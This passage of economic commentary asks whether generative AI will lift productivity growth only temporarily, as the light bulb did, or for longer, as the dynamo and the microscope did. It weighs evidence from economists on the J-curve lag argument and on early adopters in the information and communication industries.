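Generative AI could also raise productivity growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did. The light bulb made work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it, but growth returned to its old rate once they all had it. For a longer boost, a technology has to keep improving and lead to further inventions, as the electric dynamo did, or make research itself more efficient, as the microscope did. In 2025 Baily and colleagues saw "substantial evidence" that generative AI does both. In a 2026 article, they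 called the evidence "suggestive".

The lag argument is hard to test because missing gains fit it as well as they fit the view that AI has little economic effect. Slok himself acknowledges that there may or may not be a J-curve for AI. To test the argument, someone must name the industries that should benefit first and a date by which they should. Information and communication firms are the obvious candidates because they adopted AI early. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics notes that their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell, which he takes as a sign that AI is already contributing. One quarter is weak evidence, and firms can cut staff for other reasons. If he is right, the gains should last after the job cuts end, and industries that adopted AI later, such as health care and finance, should begin to see them too.
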